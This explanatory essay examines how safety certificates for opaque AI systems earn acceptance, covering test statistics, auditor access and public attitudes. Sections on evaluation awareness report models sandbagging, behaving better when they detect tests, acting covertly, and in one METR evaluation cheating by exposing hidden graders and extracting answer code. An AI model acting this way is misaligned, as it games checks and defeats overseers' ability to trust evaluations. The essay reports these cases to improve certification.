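# How Safety Audits and Certifications of Opaque AI Systems Gain Public Acceptance

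## What a certificate says and what accepting it means

A safety certificate for an AI system is a formal statement by a named body, the certifier, that the system or the organisation behind it met stated criteria at a stated time. Hospitals, insurers, governments and ordinary users have to decide whether to rely on these certificates because hardly any of them can examine the systems themselves. Acceptance means their willingness to rely on the certificate or to let the certified system into use. People can accept a certificate that does not deserve acceptance, or reject one that does.

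### Why approval rests on tests and records

The difficulty starts with how developers make these systems. Most current AI systems are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic in which millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, determine how an input becomes an output. Engineers don't choose the weights themselves. Instead, a training program feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. As Barez, Wu and colleagues observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how neural networks work internally, people specify how models learn but not what they learn. So a network that sorts emergency patients contains no written rule that chest pain with low blood pressure is urgent. Whatever it has learned about chest pain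 is spread over many weights, and a single unit inside the network often responds to several unrelated things.

Researchers can interpret some of what happens inside a neural network. Early work on language networks found individual units that tracked quotation marks, brackets and negation, and by mid-2024 researchers were extracting recognisable features from models with billions of weights. But a list of features is far from explaining why a network put one patient behind another. An explanation would have to show which features mattered, how they combined, and that nothing else affected the result. Barez and colleagues list incompleteness and scale among the field's open problems and warn that a partial explanation can create false confidence. A system is opaque when nobody can inspect its reasoning well enough to explain or predict its behaviour.

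Approval of an opaque system has to rest on evidence other than its internal workings. People can test it on cases and check its outputs, examine the developer's records and question its staff, and count outcomes once the system is in service. Tests miss things, especially behaviour that appears only outside the test, but for now approval depends mostly on them.

### Five kinds of statement about one tool

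Suppose a hospital is thinking of buying an AI triage tool for its emergency department. (This example and its figures are invented.) The tool uses a nurse's notes and a patient's vital signs to assign a level of urgency.

An *evaluation* is a test of what a system can do or tends to do, with its observed behaviour as the yardstick. Testers run the tool on 4,000 past visits, in which 200 patients turned out to need immediate care, and it flags 194 of them. Their report gives that number and the conditions of the test. It leaves open why the tool missed the other six, whether those visits resemble the ones this hospital will see, and what a tired nurse does with the tool's advice at four in the morning. Even the miss rate is rough, since a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 6 per cent would sit comfortably with six misses in 200. (Usage varies. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in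 *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside scrutiny of leading AI companies, apply the word "evaluation" to any activity that measures or analyses a system or the organisation running it.)

An *audit* examines a system or its developer against stated claims or criteria, using documents, access and interviews as well as tests. Under *Conformity assessment* (ISO/IEC, 2020), a vocabulary published by two international standards bodies, someone must define the criteria before the audit starts so that the auditors know what information to collect. Auditors of the triage tool might check the developer's claim that none of the 4,000 test visits were also used as training examples, read the error logs, and question the engineers. Their findings cover only what was listed, so if nobody listed performance on patients who speak little English, a clean audit doesn't show how well the tool works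 for them.

A *certificate* reduces the findings to a verdict. In the ISO/IEC vocabulary, certification has to come from a third party, a body that is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. A developer that vouches for its own product issues a "declaration", even if it hires a consultant to do the checking, so long as the developer controls the work. The hospital's certificate might record that version 3.2 met the criteria on 1 March for adult emergency patients, with a nurse reviewing each result. It would not show how narrowly the tool passed or how demanding the criteria were, and it would not cover children or version 3.3. The certificate by itself also carries no contractual or legal guarantee.

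An AI developer's certificate might not concern the tool itself. According to *What is certification?* (2021), an explainer from the former International Accreditation Forum, certification can apply to products, processes, systems or persons, and people most often associate it with management-system standards such as ISO 9001. A developer may truthfully display a certificate for its quality management, but a patient who takes that as proof that the tool detects heart attacks has misread it.

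A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the triage tool, the argument might be that the remaining risk is tolerable because the tool misses few urgent patients, a nurse sees everyone within fifteen minutes and can overrule it, and the department goes back to manual triage if misses rise above a set level. A critic can challenge each of these steps, for example by asking whether the nurse still overrules the tool after months of good advice, but would find very little to dispute in a certificate alone. A safety case does not cover hazards that its writers failed to imagine.

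*Accreditation* is formal recognition by a higher authority that a certifier is competent and impartial. It helps the hospital judge whether the certifier's work deserves attention, but it contains no information about the triage tool.

### A good whose quality the buyer cannot judge

Economists call a product a *credence good* when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after use. Car repairs are a common example, whereas a buyer can judge a shirt by looking at it and a restaurant by eating there. Triage fits the description well. A patient whom the tool ranked low and who recovered after a three-hour wait cannot tell good judgement from luck, and one who got worse in the waiting room cannot tell whether an experienced nurse would have done better. The hospital can judge somewhat better if it follows up the thousands of cases it sees, though even thousands may be too few to reveal rare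 failures.

Sellers of credence goods usually know more than buyers, and this can spoil the market for everyone. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026), a Digital Trust Council paper that argues for certification, uses the economist George Akerlof's "market for lemons" to explain how. If buyers cannot tell a careful developer's product from an imitation marketed the same way, they pay less for both, and the careful developer never recovers the cost of its care. Investors seem to have the same problem. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture-capital practitioners cited in the paper, 73 per cent agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices are likely to do better financially, but only 14 per cent rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. The sample was small and the respondents were grading themselves, so this is weak evidence. The problem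 is also worse for credence goods than for Akerlof's used cars, because the buyer of a car eventually discovers its defects, while the buyer of a credence good may never do so.

Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that a developer that publishes its weaknesses puts itself at a disadvantage, because competitors and plaintiffs can use the information, while a rival that stays silent faces no penalty. The public may also not believe what developers disclose. In a 2025 Pew survey that the paper cites, 59 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Brundage and colleagues add that the developer, which has full access to the system, has a stake in the assessment, and that outsiders who may have no stake often lack the access they need.

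This is why there is demand for a third party with access to the tool and no stake in the result. One proper examination could serve hundreds of hospitals that would otherwise each have to attempt their own. But a patient cannot judge the quality of the examination either, before or after, so certification is itself a credence good. It moves the problem from the tool to the certifier, which helps only if outsiders find certifiers easier to judge than tools.

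### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is something people give, and trustworthiness is a quality that the person or institution receiving it may or may not have. In her 2009 keynote *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complained that there is an enormous amount of public debate about trust and very little about trustworthiness. She values audit because a good one can reveal who is trustworthy and so give people reasons to grant or refuse trust. Forms of audit that encourage trust in the untrustworthy are, in her view, not worth having. More trust is therefore the wrong goal, and her later talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?* sets the aim as trust "intelligently placed and intelligently refused".

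To place trust well, people need some evidence of honesty, reliability, competence and motivation. Polls don't supply it. In 2007, 90 per cent of respondents told Ipsos MORI that they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, but this attitude to doctors in general doesn't help anyone decide whether to believe a particular doctor. Conduct is a better guide to whether people trust, as O'Neill argued in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), but only where they can opt out. People who mistrust tap water can buy bottled water, but patients who arrive by ambulance can't choose a hospital by its triage software, so a full waiting room is poor evidence that they accept the software's certificate.

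Acceptance is *warranted* when the evidence behind the certificate justifies it. People may accept or reject a certificate whether or not acceptance is warranted, which gives four combinations. O'Neill gives the examples of Madoff, the vaccine and the exams.

| | The evidence justifies acceptance | The evidence does not justify acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| People accept | Motorists buy a car model that passed demanding crash tests and has a good record on the road. | Investors, seasoned professionals among them, entrusted billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. |
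| People reject | Some parents in Germany and Britain refused the MMR vaccine and exposed children to measles. | Employers shrug off rising exam scores because their new recruits have learned less than they would expect. |

Whether acceptance is warranted depends on the evidence, not on how things turn out. A hospital that buys the tool on a flimsy certificate and then gets good results for a year has been lucky. Warranted acceptance also differs from the intelligent acceptance O'Neill wants. A patient who believes every certificate will be right about the sound ones without having judged any of them.

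O'Neill seems to go too far when she calls the empirical study of trust "largely a distraction". In one of her own examples, parents did harm by refusing a sound vaccine, and nobody can reduce that kind of harm without finding out why people refuse. But her warning does apply when a developer or regulator makes the common mistake of presenting high acceptance as proof that a certificate is good.

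### The chain from the system to the public

The patient in the waiting room never sees the 4,000 test visits. At most, they see a line on a poster or a website. That line depends on a chain that runs from the system through the test evidence, the certifier and the certifier's overseer to the public report.

The certificate applies only if the tool in use is the one the certifier examined. If the developer ships version 3.3, or the hospital starts using the tool on children, the documents in the file remain accurate but no longer apply. Brundage and colleagues think an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want findings to carry explicit conditions and to lapse when those conditions no longer hold. The ISO/IEC vocabulary already has terms for repeat checks and for suspending or withdrawing a certificate, but somebody has to notice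 that the system or its use has changed.

If the test evidence is bad, people who rely on it will pass on a wrong number in good faith. For example, some of the 4,000 visits may have leaked into the training data, so that the tool was partly reproducing memorized answers. A good certifier would check for that. An incompetent one would miss it, and one that depended on the developer might prefer not to look, in which case the certificate gives the patient about as much reason to trust the tool as an advertisement would.

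The overseer exists to catch bad certifiers. Without one, careless certifiers stay in business and careful ones cannot prove that they are different, which is the market for lemons again, this time among certifiers. Established fields have accreditation bodies for this, and a further layer above them. *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, a page from the US accreditation body ANAB, describes the organisation that since 1 January 2026 has managed the arrangements by which accreditors recognise one another's work internationally. At that time, much of this was still a proposal for the most capable AI systems. Brundage and colleagues recommended both an accreditation programme for AI auditors and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

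Adding an overseer raises the question of whether that overseer can be trusted. O'Neill thinks the old question of who guards the guardians has no complete answer, because every guarantee ultimately depends on somebody's trust. If she is right, adding overseers cannot remove the need for trust, and it is more useful to ask whether each new one makes failures at lower levels easier to spot.

An unreadable public report can lead people to refuse a sound certificate, whereas broken evidence or a captive certifier leads them to accept one they shouldn't. O'Neill gives the example of medical consent forms so complex that patients sign them without understanding them and may trust their doctors less than if they had heard a simple, honest account. School league tables are easy to read, but only because they assume that exam marks in every subject are equivalent, which few people believe. She suspects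 that failures of this kind help explain why reported trust fell over the same decades in which audit and accountability grew. Her guess is plausible, but it depends on the kind of polls she tells her audience not to rely on.

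## What tests can show when the reasoning is hidden

Medicine has long approved treatments that nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane showed in 1971 how it works, and psychiatrists still cannot say for certain why lithium steadies the moods of people with bipolar disorder. The philosopher Alex John London used both drugs as examples in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), where he argued against the view that doctors should rely on an AI system only if someone can explain its conclusions. If trials can justify prescribing a drug without an explanation of how it works, they can in principle justify using an opaque diagnostic tool.

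### How far the argument from medicine carries

London starts from the state of medical knowledge. Doctors understand the causes of many diseases only in part, and their theories often turn out to be wrong, so a plausible account of why a treatment should work is weak evidence that it does. Cardiologists had a harsh lesson in this in the 1980s. Irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death in people who had survived a heart attack, and certain drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, so it seemed obvious that the drugs would save lives. When the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of them with a placebo, more of the patients on the drugs died. A trial can catch such an error even if everyone has the mechanism wrong. London concludes that regulators should ask for verified accuracy at a defined task, and that choosing a less accurate system because it is easier to explain can harm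 patients. (Members of the public seem to lean the same way when researchers make them choose, though his argument doesn't depend on it.)

This applies fairly well to the hospital's triage tool, which has one task, a known group of patients, and countable mistakes. But a drug trial compares deaths and recoveries among people who received the treatment with those among people who did not. The test on past visits showed only how many of the urgent patients the tool flagged. To find out whether patients do better when a nurse has the tool, the hospital would need to compare departments that use it with departments that don't.

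Drugs are also easier to test in other ways. Aspirin is the same molecule in every packet, and human bodies are similar enough that a result in several thousand patients usually holds for the next million. Even before researchers knew how aspirin worked, they knew a great deal about the human body. They know much less about which inputs a neural network processes in similar ways, so they have less reason to expect good behaviour on tested cases to extend to untested ones. Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions, whereas people use a general-purpose AI model for tasks as different as legal advice and computer code. An AI model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do.

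London was writing about medical systems with defined tasks, so none of this refutes his argument, but it does mean the argument supports certificates for narrow systems much better than for general ones.

### What ten thousand clean tests prove

Suppose an AI system passes all 10,000 of its tests, and people then use it a million times a day. How many failures a day should they be prepared for?

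If a system's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians conventionally reject any value of *p* that would make such a run less than 5 per cent likely, so the largest *p* they keep satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. This result is called the *rule of three*. It says that if a system passes *n* independent, representative tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95 per cent confidence.

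For 10,000 clean tests the limit is 3 in 10,000, and at a million uses a day that leaves room for up to 300 failures a day. The figure is a ceiling and not a forecast. The system may never fail at all, but 10,000 tests are too few to tell that system apart from one that fails a couple of hundred times a day. Bringing the ceiling down to one failure a day would take three million clean tests. A single failure among the 10,000 would raise it to about 470. (Developers of driverless cars face the same arithmetic in miles.)

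A system with a failure rate right at the ceiling still has a 5 per cent chance of a clean run, so a developer that tests twenty such versions can expect about one to pass. If the certificate lists only that version, its 95 per cent confidence level means very little.

Another easy mistake is to count tests in which the failure could not have occurred. Suppose the triage tool had caught every urgent patient in its 4,000 visits. Only 200 of those patients were urgent, so *n* is 200 for missed emergencies, and under the rule the miss rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent, or one urgent patient in 67. The other 3,800 visits are evidence about false alarms.

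The rule assumes that the tests are independent, but often they aren't. Suppose the 10,000 tests consist of 500 scenarios, each worded twenty ways, and a system that mishandles a scenario does so in every wording. Then the testers really have 500 tests, and the ceiling rises from 300 failures a day to 6,000. Failures in service can also cluster, because every copy of a model has the same weights. The copies can all start making the same mistake at once, which doctors don't do. An average of 300 failures a day might therefore mean months without trouble, followed by many thousands of failures in the week when a new kind of input arrives.

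### When the tests differ from the use

Representative tests contain the kinds of cases the system will handle in use, in the same proportions. Past records often fail this condition in ways that are hard to spot. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues, describes a well-known case in which a model trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. This was true in the records because doctors had sent the patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved them. Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would have confirmed its accuracy. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, it would have taken away the treatment that made those patients look safe.

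The gap between tests and use is wider for general-purpose models, and the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has documented it in its own work. METR's best-known measure is the *50% time horizon*, which Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, defined as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that an AI model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, run the model on the same tasks, fit a curve of the model's success against human time, and find where the curve crosses 50 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model in early 2025, had a time horizon of around 50 minutes.

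METR itself lists several ways in which these tasks differ from ordinary work, and Witkin's *Against the METR graph* uses them to criticise the benchmark. A computer can score every task automatically, which rules out most work that calls for judgement. No task involves other autonomous agents, few require the model to economise on a scarce resource, and mistakes have severe consequences in very few. Witkin concludes that it is hard to say what of substance anyone can learn from the benchmark. I think that goes too far, because we can learn something from any measure that ranks successive models on a fixed and published kind of work, but he is right that a result on such tasks doesn't transfer to messier ones without further evidence.

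Alex Mallen of Redwood Research made a similar point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, saying it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test. Deliberate misuse makes the problem worse, because the rule of three applies to cases drawn at random, while an attacker looks for the one request in a million that works and then repeats it. Random tests therefore set no useful limit on the risk from attackers. Testers can search for weaknesses themselves, but their results are reliable only to the extent that they search better than the attackers do.

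### When the system detects the test

Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests AI models for deception, defines *evaluation awareness* as the capability to distinguish testing from deployment and adapt behaviour accordingly. A model might hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*, or act more cooperatively than it otherwise would. Running more tests doesn't help if the model behaves differently whenever it detects one. Even ten million clean results would show only that it rarely fails under test, not how often it fails in use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests this way because engineers had written software to do it, but an AI model can learn to do it in training without anyone intending it.

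*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could tell records of tests from records of real use. Given one of each, the best model at the time ranked the pair correctly in about 83 per cent of cases, compared with 92 per cent for human readers. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, 2025) examined whether this recognition changes behaviour. The researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its user, and covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent across 26 kinds of test. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers manipulated this awareness, covert actions were rarer if the model thought it was being tested and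 more common if it did not, so they could not rule out that awareness accounted for part of the improvement.

The 2026 evidence is more mixed. In August, researchers at the nonprofit lab Transluce gave leading models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the models answered more cautiously and reasoned at greater length for users who appeared to be AI-company employees. The effects were small on average. More troubling, older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, and newer ones no longer do. A low rate of written remarks about being tested is therefore less reassuring than it was in 2025, when it was only modestly so.

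OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam, quoted by NPR, thinks developers are losing the ability to evaluate models in settings where the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen is less pessimistic and sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of a very long-term goal. Both could be right, since a model may respond to signs of a test without having any plan beyond it. But that response alone is enough to make a certificate less reliable.

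One remedy is to study the model in ordinary use, where there is no test for it to detect. Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, recommended this to Krywko. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce objects that sampling real conversations doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. His objection matters most when people want a certificate before the system goes into use.

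### One model and three results

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, shows how much a test result can depend on a scoring decision. METR ran the model on its software tasks and found more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. It defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallowed. In one case the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to expose the hidden tests that would grade it, and in another it extracted source code containing the expected answer. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways, treating these attempts differently each time.

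| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The largest figure is at least 24 times the smallest. Counting cheating as failure measures what the model achieves within the rules. This probably understates its ability, since it might have been able to solve the same tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, though the ability to break out of a test is itself relevant to someone worried about hacking. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval runs to more than a year of continuous work.

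METR considered none of the three numbers robust. It still concluded that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The conclusion may well be correct. But a reader who saw only "independent evaluation: threshold not reached" would naturally assume that the conclusion rested on the independent test, when it rested partly on scores supplied by the developer.

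METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, because if OpenAI's monitoring caught cheating and concealment, it would probably catch something worse. If the next model appears to misbehave much less, the training may have worked, or the model may have learned to evade the monitoring. METR says that a traditional test before release cannot tell which. A cleaner result could therefore be worse news, at least until someone with deep access to the company's internal systems has checked.

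### Why capability is getting harder to measure

A test measures ability only while the subject still fails some of it, so a task suite becomes less useful for comparing models once they complete nearly all of its longest tasks. Lee (2026) warned in April, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's chart might soon be obsolete. Adding harder tasks extends a suite's range, but it can also shift the estimates for models that have not changed. When METR revised its suite in January 2026, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent (METR, 2026).

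Outside statisticians have since tested how reliable the estimates are. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyses 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It finds that difficulty hardly changes between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a blog analysis with published code, examines the uncertainty in the human times. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If the estimate is ten hours,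 the true horizon might be as short as four hours or as long as 23. This is a problem for certifiers, because a certificate with a threshold depends on a system's individual horizon, which is less certain than the trend.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 20 November 2026. It concluded that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, the new suite includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress remained exponential for some capabilities, but the models were weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none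 of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Open-ended tasks are closer to real work, but a person has to mark them, which is slow, and markers can disagree. Tests with automatic scoring avoid both problems by leaving out such tasks.

Internal figures from one developer support this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 per cent in March to 35 per cent in October. Even the lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, taken at face value, implies that a model like it would succeed at more than half of such tasks. The comparison is rough, since the tasks and the ways of judging success differ, and the internal figures are the company's own. They also vary widely with the type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs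 to 25 per cent for writing some of the code that serves models to users. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Ramez Naam attributes the gap to a selection effect. He argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut work because they need tasks that a machine can mark as success or failure. His explanation fits METR's findings on judgement, though it doesn't show that the gap will last.

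### Why access is not evidence

Leading developers have promised to let evaluators into the company, which seems a natural response to the limits of outside tests. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful. Access gives evaluators an opportunity to gather evidence, but they still have to find something that bears on the claim being evaluated, and the people who rely on that claim have to be able to learn what the evaluators found and how they found it.

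Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, observe that external evaluators often get limited access, little information and little time, which can make their work less rigorous and less deserving of confidence. The biology evaluator SecureBio had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release, NPR reports, although under the standard it follows, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Chiodo told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, because auditors primarily need people who can answer questions.

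Even when auditors have good evidence, the public may not be able to see it. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in 2026 and concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. The researchers may have had excellent grounds for their conclusion, but readers of the published version cannot examine them and have to trust METR's competence and honesty. Such trust can be a reasonable basis for acceptance, as it is when a patient believes a surgeon, but the length of the visit adds little to it.

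### What looking inside can add

Deeper access to a model can provide evidence that no outside test can. Apollo Research wants external evaluators to have *white-box* access, which would let them examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. They could then check directly for evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) describes finding internal patterns associated with recognising a test, suppressing them, and running the tests again. The model misbehaved more often in some of the repeated tests. The difference between the two runs gives a rough idea of how much of the good behaviour depended on the model recognising the test.

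Suppressing an internal pattern may disturb other parts of the model's processing, and researchers still understand these networks too incompletely to be sure they have found every pattern that matters. Interpretability is therefore more useful, for now, for casting doubt on a clean test result than for confirming one. A certifier has good reason to discount a model's behaviour if a probe of its internals shows that it detected the test, but a probe that finds nothing doesn't rule out detection, because it may have missed the signal.

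A model's written reasoning is easier to inspect than its internals, and METR had access to it for GPT-5.6 Sol. But written reasoning can mislead, especially if developers train a model to keep objectionable thoughts out of it, because the model may then stop writing them down without changing its behavior. METR credits OpenAI with avoiding such training, and O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, urges policymakers to ensure that model reasoning stays readable to humans.

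Caruana's pneumonia case suggests a more modest use of interpretability that works today. His colleagues discovered the asthma problem because it appeared as a rule in a simpler, readable model trained on the same records. For a narrow task such as triage, a developer can train a readable model alongside the opaque one and ask doctors to look for rules that make no medical sense. This may expose a fault in the data that both models learned from, although it won't explain the opaque one.

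### What a careful certificate would claim

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, treats safety evaluations as experiments and borrows two questions from meetings where scientists critique one another's papers: what did the researchers measure, and what claims does that support? Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* similarly asks policymakers to compare the claim with the test and look for evidence connecting them. Most overclaiming happens in making that connection. As *The limits of black box evaluations* argues, tests of inputs and outputs are not sufficient without further assumptions, and a certificate that omits those assumptions presents them as findings.

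For the triage tool, a careful certificate might read like this:

> Version 3.2 missed 6 of 200 urgent adult patients in a random sample of 4,000 visits to two city hospitals in 2025. On similar visits, we expect it to miss about 1 to 6 per cent of urgent adults. We checked that the developer had not trained it on these visits. We did not test it on children or study whether patients do better when nurses use it.

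A buyer can act on every sentence of that statement. Unlike the label "certified safe," it would let a rural hospital know to run its own test first and a children's hospital know to look elsewhere.

A certificate for a general-purpose model needs more detail and can support fewer claims. It should give an upper limit on the failure rate for each tested use, rather than one figure for the whole model, and count tests that tend to pass or fail together as one. If the result depends on how the testers scored cheating, the certificate should report the result under each reasonable scoring method, as METR did. It should also describe how the testers looked for evaluation awareness and state which conclusions rely on the developer's figures. If the model's longest tasks fall beyond the range in which the test is reliable, the certificate should state that the testers could not measure its ability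 beyond that range.

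## Whether people want an explanation or a tested record

Even a careful certificate for the triage tool would give a patient who has waited three hours the tool's miss rate but not the reason it ranked her low. London argued that regulators should be content with verified accuracy, but patients, job applicants and defendants may not be. In the research so far, most people accept an opaque system for medical decisions if researchers tell them it is more accurate, though many want reasons when the decision concerns a job or a prosecution.

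### When people cannot have both

*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. First, representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated how important it was that an AI system be understandable "even if it performs accurately". The averages were 3.70 and 3.68 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "moderately important", and high-stakes uses scored about a point and a half above low-stakes ones. Another 261 Americans rated systems of differing accuracy, and they still rated the importance of explanation at 3.7 or more even for a system that was right 90 per cent of the time.

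The researchers then had participants move a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They did this for five decisions: who gets a flu vaccine, where to send first responders after a hurricane, whether to pay an insurance claim, whom to hire, and which standby passengers may board a flight. A group of 112 online workers and a representative sample of 1,344 Americans both leaned towards accuracy.

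The lean toward accuracy was modest, at about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread. If the answers followed a bell curve, which they may not, about 60 per cent would fall on the accuracy side. Few people would want a system that is never right, however well its decisions were explained, so the lean's small size is more surprising than its direction. Nussberger and colleagues also concede that they defined accuracy as making fewer "mistakes", which may have made it more attractive.

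High stakes and scarce resources made people favour accuracy slightly more, though the effects were tiny in the larger sample (0.06 and 0.03 standard deviations). The same conditions had made people rate explanation as more important when accuracy wasn't at risk. These results are compatible, because someone competing for one of the last vaccine doses has more reason to care about both accuracy and explanation.

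These findings concern what people say they would prefer. Nussberger and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on what people do, in which participants avoided relying on an AI system that recommended jokes if it seemed opaque, even though they knew it outperformed humans. The stakes of choosing a joke are low, so the result may not carry over to medicine, but it gives reason to doubt that a good record always wins people over.

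### The juries in Manchester and Coventry

An answer on a slider reflects a few minutes' thought, whereas members of a *citizens' jury* hear expert witnesses and deliberate for several days before they vote. In February 2019, Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and a patient-safety research centre in Manchester commissioned two such juries. The ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019) reported the results first, and *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) analysed them in more detail.

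The organisers chose 36 jurors, 18 for each city, from 451 applicants, most of whom they found through a job website. They matched the jurors to the English population by age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment, and tried to match their views on automation to those of 2,074 adults in a national survey. They interviewed candidates by phone to exclude anyone with expertise or a stake in the result. Each juror received £500 for five days.

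During the first two days, the jurors heard a talk on the trade-off between accuracy and explanation, another on data-protection law, and a witness for each side. They then spent two days on four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. In each, they could choose a system that was 75 per cent accurate and explained its decisions fully, one that was 85 per cent accurate with a partial explanation, or one that was 95 per cent accurate with none. The organisers picked these figures to make the choice clear, not because real systems perform that way.

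| Scenario | 75% accurate, full explanation | 85% accurate, partial explanation | 95% accurate, no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Kidney matching | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Recruitment | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

The two juries voted similarly except on recruitment, where Manchester's jurors split evenly among the three systems and 14 of Coventry's 18 chose the middle one.

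In the medical scenarios, jurors thought a quick and correct answer mattered most. One group compared a kidney match to a lottery win, since the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls were drawn. For job applicants and offenders, jurors thought an explanation would help people challenge a decision, do better next time, or check that the system was not biased. Most jurors expected explanations from AI mainly where they would expect them from a human, and none wanted them in every context.

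Some jurors seem to have doubted the accuracy figure, which may account for some of the votes for explanation. They didn't think there was necessarily one best person for a job, and one juror in Manchester doubted that AI could detect anything as abstract as the potential to reoffend. "95 per cent accurate" has a fairly clear meaning for stroke diagnosis, because doctors can usually establish later whether a patient had a stroke, but its meaning is much less clear for a shortlist of job applicants.

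The jurors' votes differed greatly between medicine and the other fields, but they are weak evidence of how much the public's views differ. Jurors deliberated together after hearing the same witnesses, so their votes are closer to two independent observations than to 36. The medical scenarios also had different kinds of witnesses, including a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity. Witnesses for the other scenarios were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, and nobody spoke as a rejected applicant. When the ICO discussed the findings with industry, some participants wondered whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being the patient with the wrong diagnosis.

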